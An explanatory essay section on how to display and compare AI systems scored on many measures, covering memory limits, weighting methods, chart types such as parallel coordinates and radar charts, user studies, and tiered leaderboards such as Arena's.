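The rule also draws on Miller's discussion of short-term memory, which reported that people could repeat about seven items. Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) lowers this estimate to three to five "chunks" when people cannot rehearse the items or group them further. A chunk is a set of items that someone remembers as a unit, such as the digits 911. The limit also varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites experiments in which people remembered about eight digits, six words, four or five colours,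 and only one or two shaded cubes.

None of these numbers is a proven limit on the columns of a table, because the reader can look back at the table. Miller himself suspected that the recurring sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Memory may still matter when the reader weighs one system against another. Choosing between A and C means balancing four differences on measures 1 to 4, and would mean balancing 20 if there were 20 measures. A reader would probably concentrate on a few and neglect the rest, but the memory experiments didn't test this.

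### How many judgements the reader must supply

A weighted average needs one weight per measure, so the work of setting weights grows in proportion to the number of measures, m. But with 20 measures the average weight is 5%, and few people could explain why one measure deserves 4% and another 6%. In the analytic hierarchy process, people instead judge which of two measures matters more and by how much, which is easier. Comparing every pair takes m(m − 1)/2 judgements.

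| Measures | Weights | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,225 |

At ten seconds per answer, comparing every pair of 20 measures would take about half an hour, and comparing every pair of 50 would take more than three hours. Many of the answers are redundant. For example, if truthfulness matters twice as much as speed, and speed three times as much as price, then truthfulness should matter six times as much as price. In principle, m − 1 answers can set the weights for m measures, and the others only reveal inconsistencies.

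Grouping reduces the work further. With 20 measures in four groups of five, the reader makes 6 comparisons between groups and 10 within each group, or 46 in total. This assumes that the relative importance of two measures in one group doesn't depend on the scores in another.

People may not have settled weights to report. *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice* (Cibulski, 2024) describes preferences as something people form step by step while choosing. A buyer might give little weight to answering harmless requests until they see that E answers only 55% of them. Anyone who collects weights should therefore show people the systems first, or at least let them revise their answers afterwards.

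### What each display keeps and loses

Comparing long lists of scores without support is very demanding, as Miettinen (2014) notes in *Survey of Methods to Visualize Alternatives in Multiple Criteria Decision Making Problems*. Five kinds of chart are common.

| Display | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter plot | Exact positions and the front on two measures | All other measures |
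| Parallel coordinates | Every score, and dominance between two systems | Clarity when there are many lines |
| Heat map | Every score, in a compact grid | Small differences, unless it prints the numbers |
| Projection to two dimensions | Rough similarity between systems | The individual scores and any direction of "better" |
| Radar chart | The profile of one or two systems | A fair overall comparison, because area depends on axis order |

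A *scatter plot matrix* has a plot for every pair of measures, so 10 measures need 45 plots and 20 need 190. Even the full set can mislead readers. Suppose a system scores 0.50 on each of three measures and its three rivals score (0.60, 0.60, 0.10), (0.60, 0.10, 0.60) and (0.10, 0.60, 0.60). In every plot, one of the rivals beats the system on both measures, but no rival beats it on all three.

*Parallel coordinates* give each measure a vertical axis and draw each system as a line that crosses every axis at the system's score. B's line lies above E's across measures 1 to 4, so B's dominance is easy to see. The lines of A and B cross three times when the axes run in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but only once in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. Crossings show conflicts only between measures on neighbouring axes. A chart of ten measures has nine neighbouring pairs out of 45, so showing every pair takes five charts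 with different orders. *Pattern Driven Design of Visualizations for High Dimensional Data* (Blumenschein, 2020) also describes how these charts distort the way people see clusters.

Miller's results do apply to a *heat map*, which is a table with coloured cells. He cites a limit of 2.3 bits, or about five levels, for judging brightness. Five shades spread over a scale from 0 to 1 would each cover 0.20, so refusal scores of 0.80 and 0.90 could look the same. People can see finer differences between adjacent cells, and printing the score in each cell removes the problem.

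A *projection* reduces all the measures to two coordinates, often the first two principal components, and puts similar systems near each other on a map. On measures 1 to 4, these components preserve 91% of the variance, but the map still puts C closest to E, which C dominates. C's closest match on the four standardised scores is B. A projection can help readers find groups of similar systems, but it is a poor basis for choosing a system.

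A *radar chart*, which Özbulak and colleagues used for their indicators, can also show the measures themselves, with one polygon per system. If one system dominates another, its polygon encloses the other's. If neither dominates, comparing the polygons' areas can mislead readers, because the areas again depend on the order of the axes. With four axes, for example, the area is half the sum of the products of neighbouring scores.

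| Order of measures around the chart | Area of A | Area of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 1.125 | 1.120 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 1.120 | 1.125 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.105 | 1.105 |

These are the only three orders, apart from rotations and mirror images, and they give a win for A, a win for B and a tie. The area of a four-axis polygon is half the product of two sums, each adding the scores on one pair of opposite axes. Each system's scores total 3.00, so the system that divides its total more evenly between the two pairs has the larger polygon, regardless of quality. With ten axes there are 181,440 possible orders. Doubling every score quadruples the area in any order.

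### Which displays help people choose?

Experiments have not found one display that is best for every purpose. Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making*, asked people to pick the best option using scatter plot matrices, parallel coordinates, heat maps or radar charts, and varied the number of options and measures. According to Dy's project page, *Improving Design Decisions through Data Visualisations*, participants chose on behalf of someone else. Heat maps were faster to use, but no chart had a strong advantage in accuracy.

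The same experiment comes closest to testing how many measures a reader can follow. Its evidence on complexity was mixed but suggested a limit to how many measures participants considered. People who often used charts did better, so practice may help.

In *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2018) had people choose holiday packages using parallel coordinates, scatter plot matrices and tables. They counted a choice as accurate if it fitted the person's stated preferences. The three displays did about equally well, with tables slightly ahead and faster. Taieb-Maimon, Limonad and colleagues (2013) found parallel coordinates more effective than a plain table, but they judged displays by how well people understood the trade-offs. Both results could be right, because a chart that helps people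 understand trade-offs need not be the quickest way to pick an option.

The number of options may matter too, because a long table is harder to scan than a short one. In *Information visualization for selection in Design by Shopping*, 30 participants completed 90 tests in which they chose one of 40 cars, and parallel coordinates were the best of three types of graph. Cibulski warns that many visualisation approaches focus on simplified decisions and may be of limited use in real ones. Holidays and cars are also familiar, whereas someone choosing an AI system may not know what a five-point lead on a safety benchmark means in practice.

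### Letting the reader explore

Interactive tools let people form their preferences while they look at the systems. In one approach, the reader moves a slider for each measure and the program hides every system below the chosen limits. With minimums of 0.75 for refusals and 0.60 for answering harmless requests, only B and C remain. Sliders suit a buyer better than a regulator, who should fix any limits before testing.

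Another approach is to move along the front from one system to the next. A reader who starts at C and asks for more refusals would see B, which scores 0.10 higher on refusals and 0.05 higher on truthfulness but 0.10 lower on each of the other two measures. The reader only has to decide whether that exchange is worthwhile. With four systems on the front, three comparisons are enough to find a favourite if the reader's choices are consistent. The number of comparisons doesn't depend on the number of measures, though each comparison becomes harder as measures are added.

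Some tools also use the reader's choices to create new options. *Interactive Optimization With Parallel Coordinates* describes one for urban planning, in which the reader uses the chart to steer the search for further plans. A developer could do something similar with a model's adjustable settings, but a buyer usually has to choose among finished products. Oral (2023) reviewed visualisation tools for decision-making and found surprisingly few that support every stage of the process.

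### Reports in tiers

A tiered report gives a headline result, then a result for each domain, such as safety or coding, and then the results of individual tests. The Future of Life Institute's index of AI companies has this structure. If 20 measures are split into four domains of five, a reader who looks at the individual tests in only one domain sees 1 + 4 + 5 = 10 numbers.

Grouping scores this way is like chunking in memory, except that someone who remembers 911 as one chunk can still recall all three digits, while an average can hide a failed test. The headline should therefore state any failure that would rule a system out. A and B both average 0.750, but if refusals have a limit of 0.75, A's headline should read "0.750, fails the limit on refusals".

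On 18 November, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), a website where people vote on models' answers, presented its results at several levels of detail. It covered 422 models but began with three picks, one for the highest score and two for good performance at a lower price. Below them, a chart plotted score against median cost per task, with 11 models on the Pareto front. Readers could also see the full ranking. Epoch AI's *Models* similarly gives 390 models a headline index and lets readers filter them or compare results on individual benchmarks.

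Arena's chart is easy to read because it has only two measures. The site's menu lists other rankings, including an Alignment Index, but readers have to combine them with the chart themselves. Even two measures can cause confusion, because the list beside the chart rounds costs to the nearest cent and gives eight of the 11 models a cost of $0.01. A reader using only the list would conclude that Gemini 3.8 Flash dominates the other seven. The chart's cost scale, which is marked from $0.001, can show differences that the rounding hides.

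The chart also omits 315 models for lack of cost data. An earlier Arena page used price per million tokens (pieces of text) and listed 12 models as top performers for their price. Only three of them are on the November front. Six of the other nine are among the omitted models, so a reader cannot tell whether better models have overtaken them or they are absent only because their cost data are missing.
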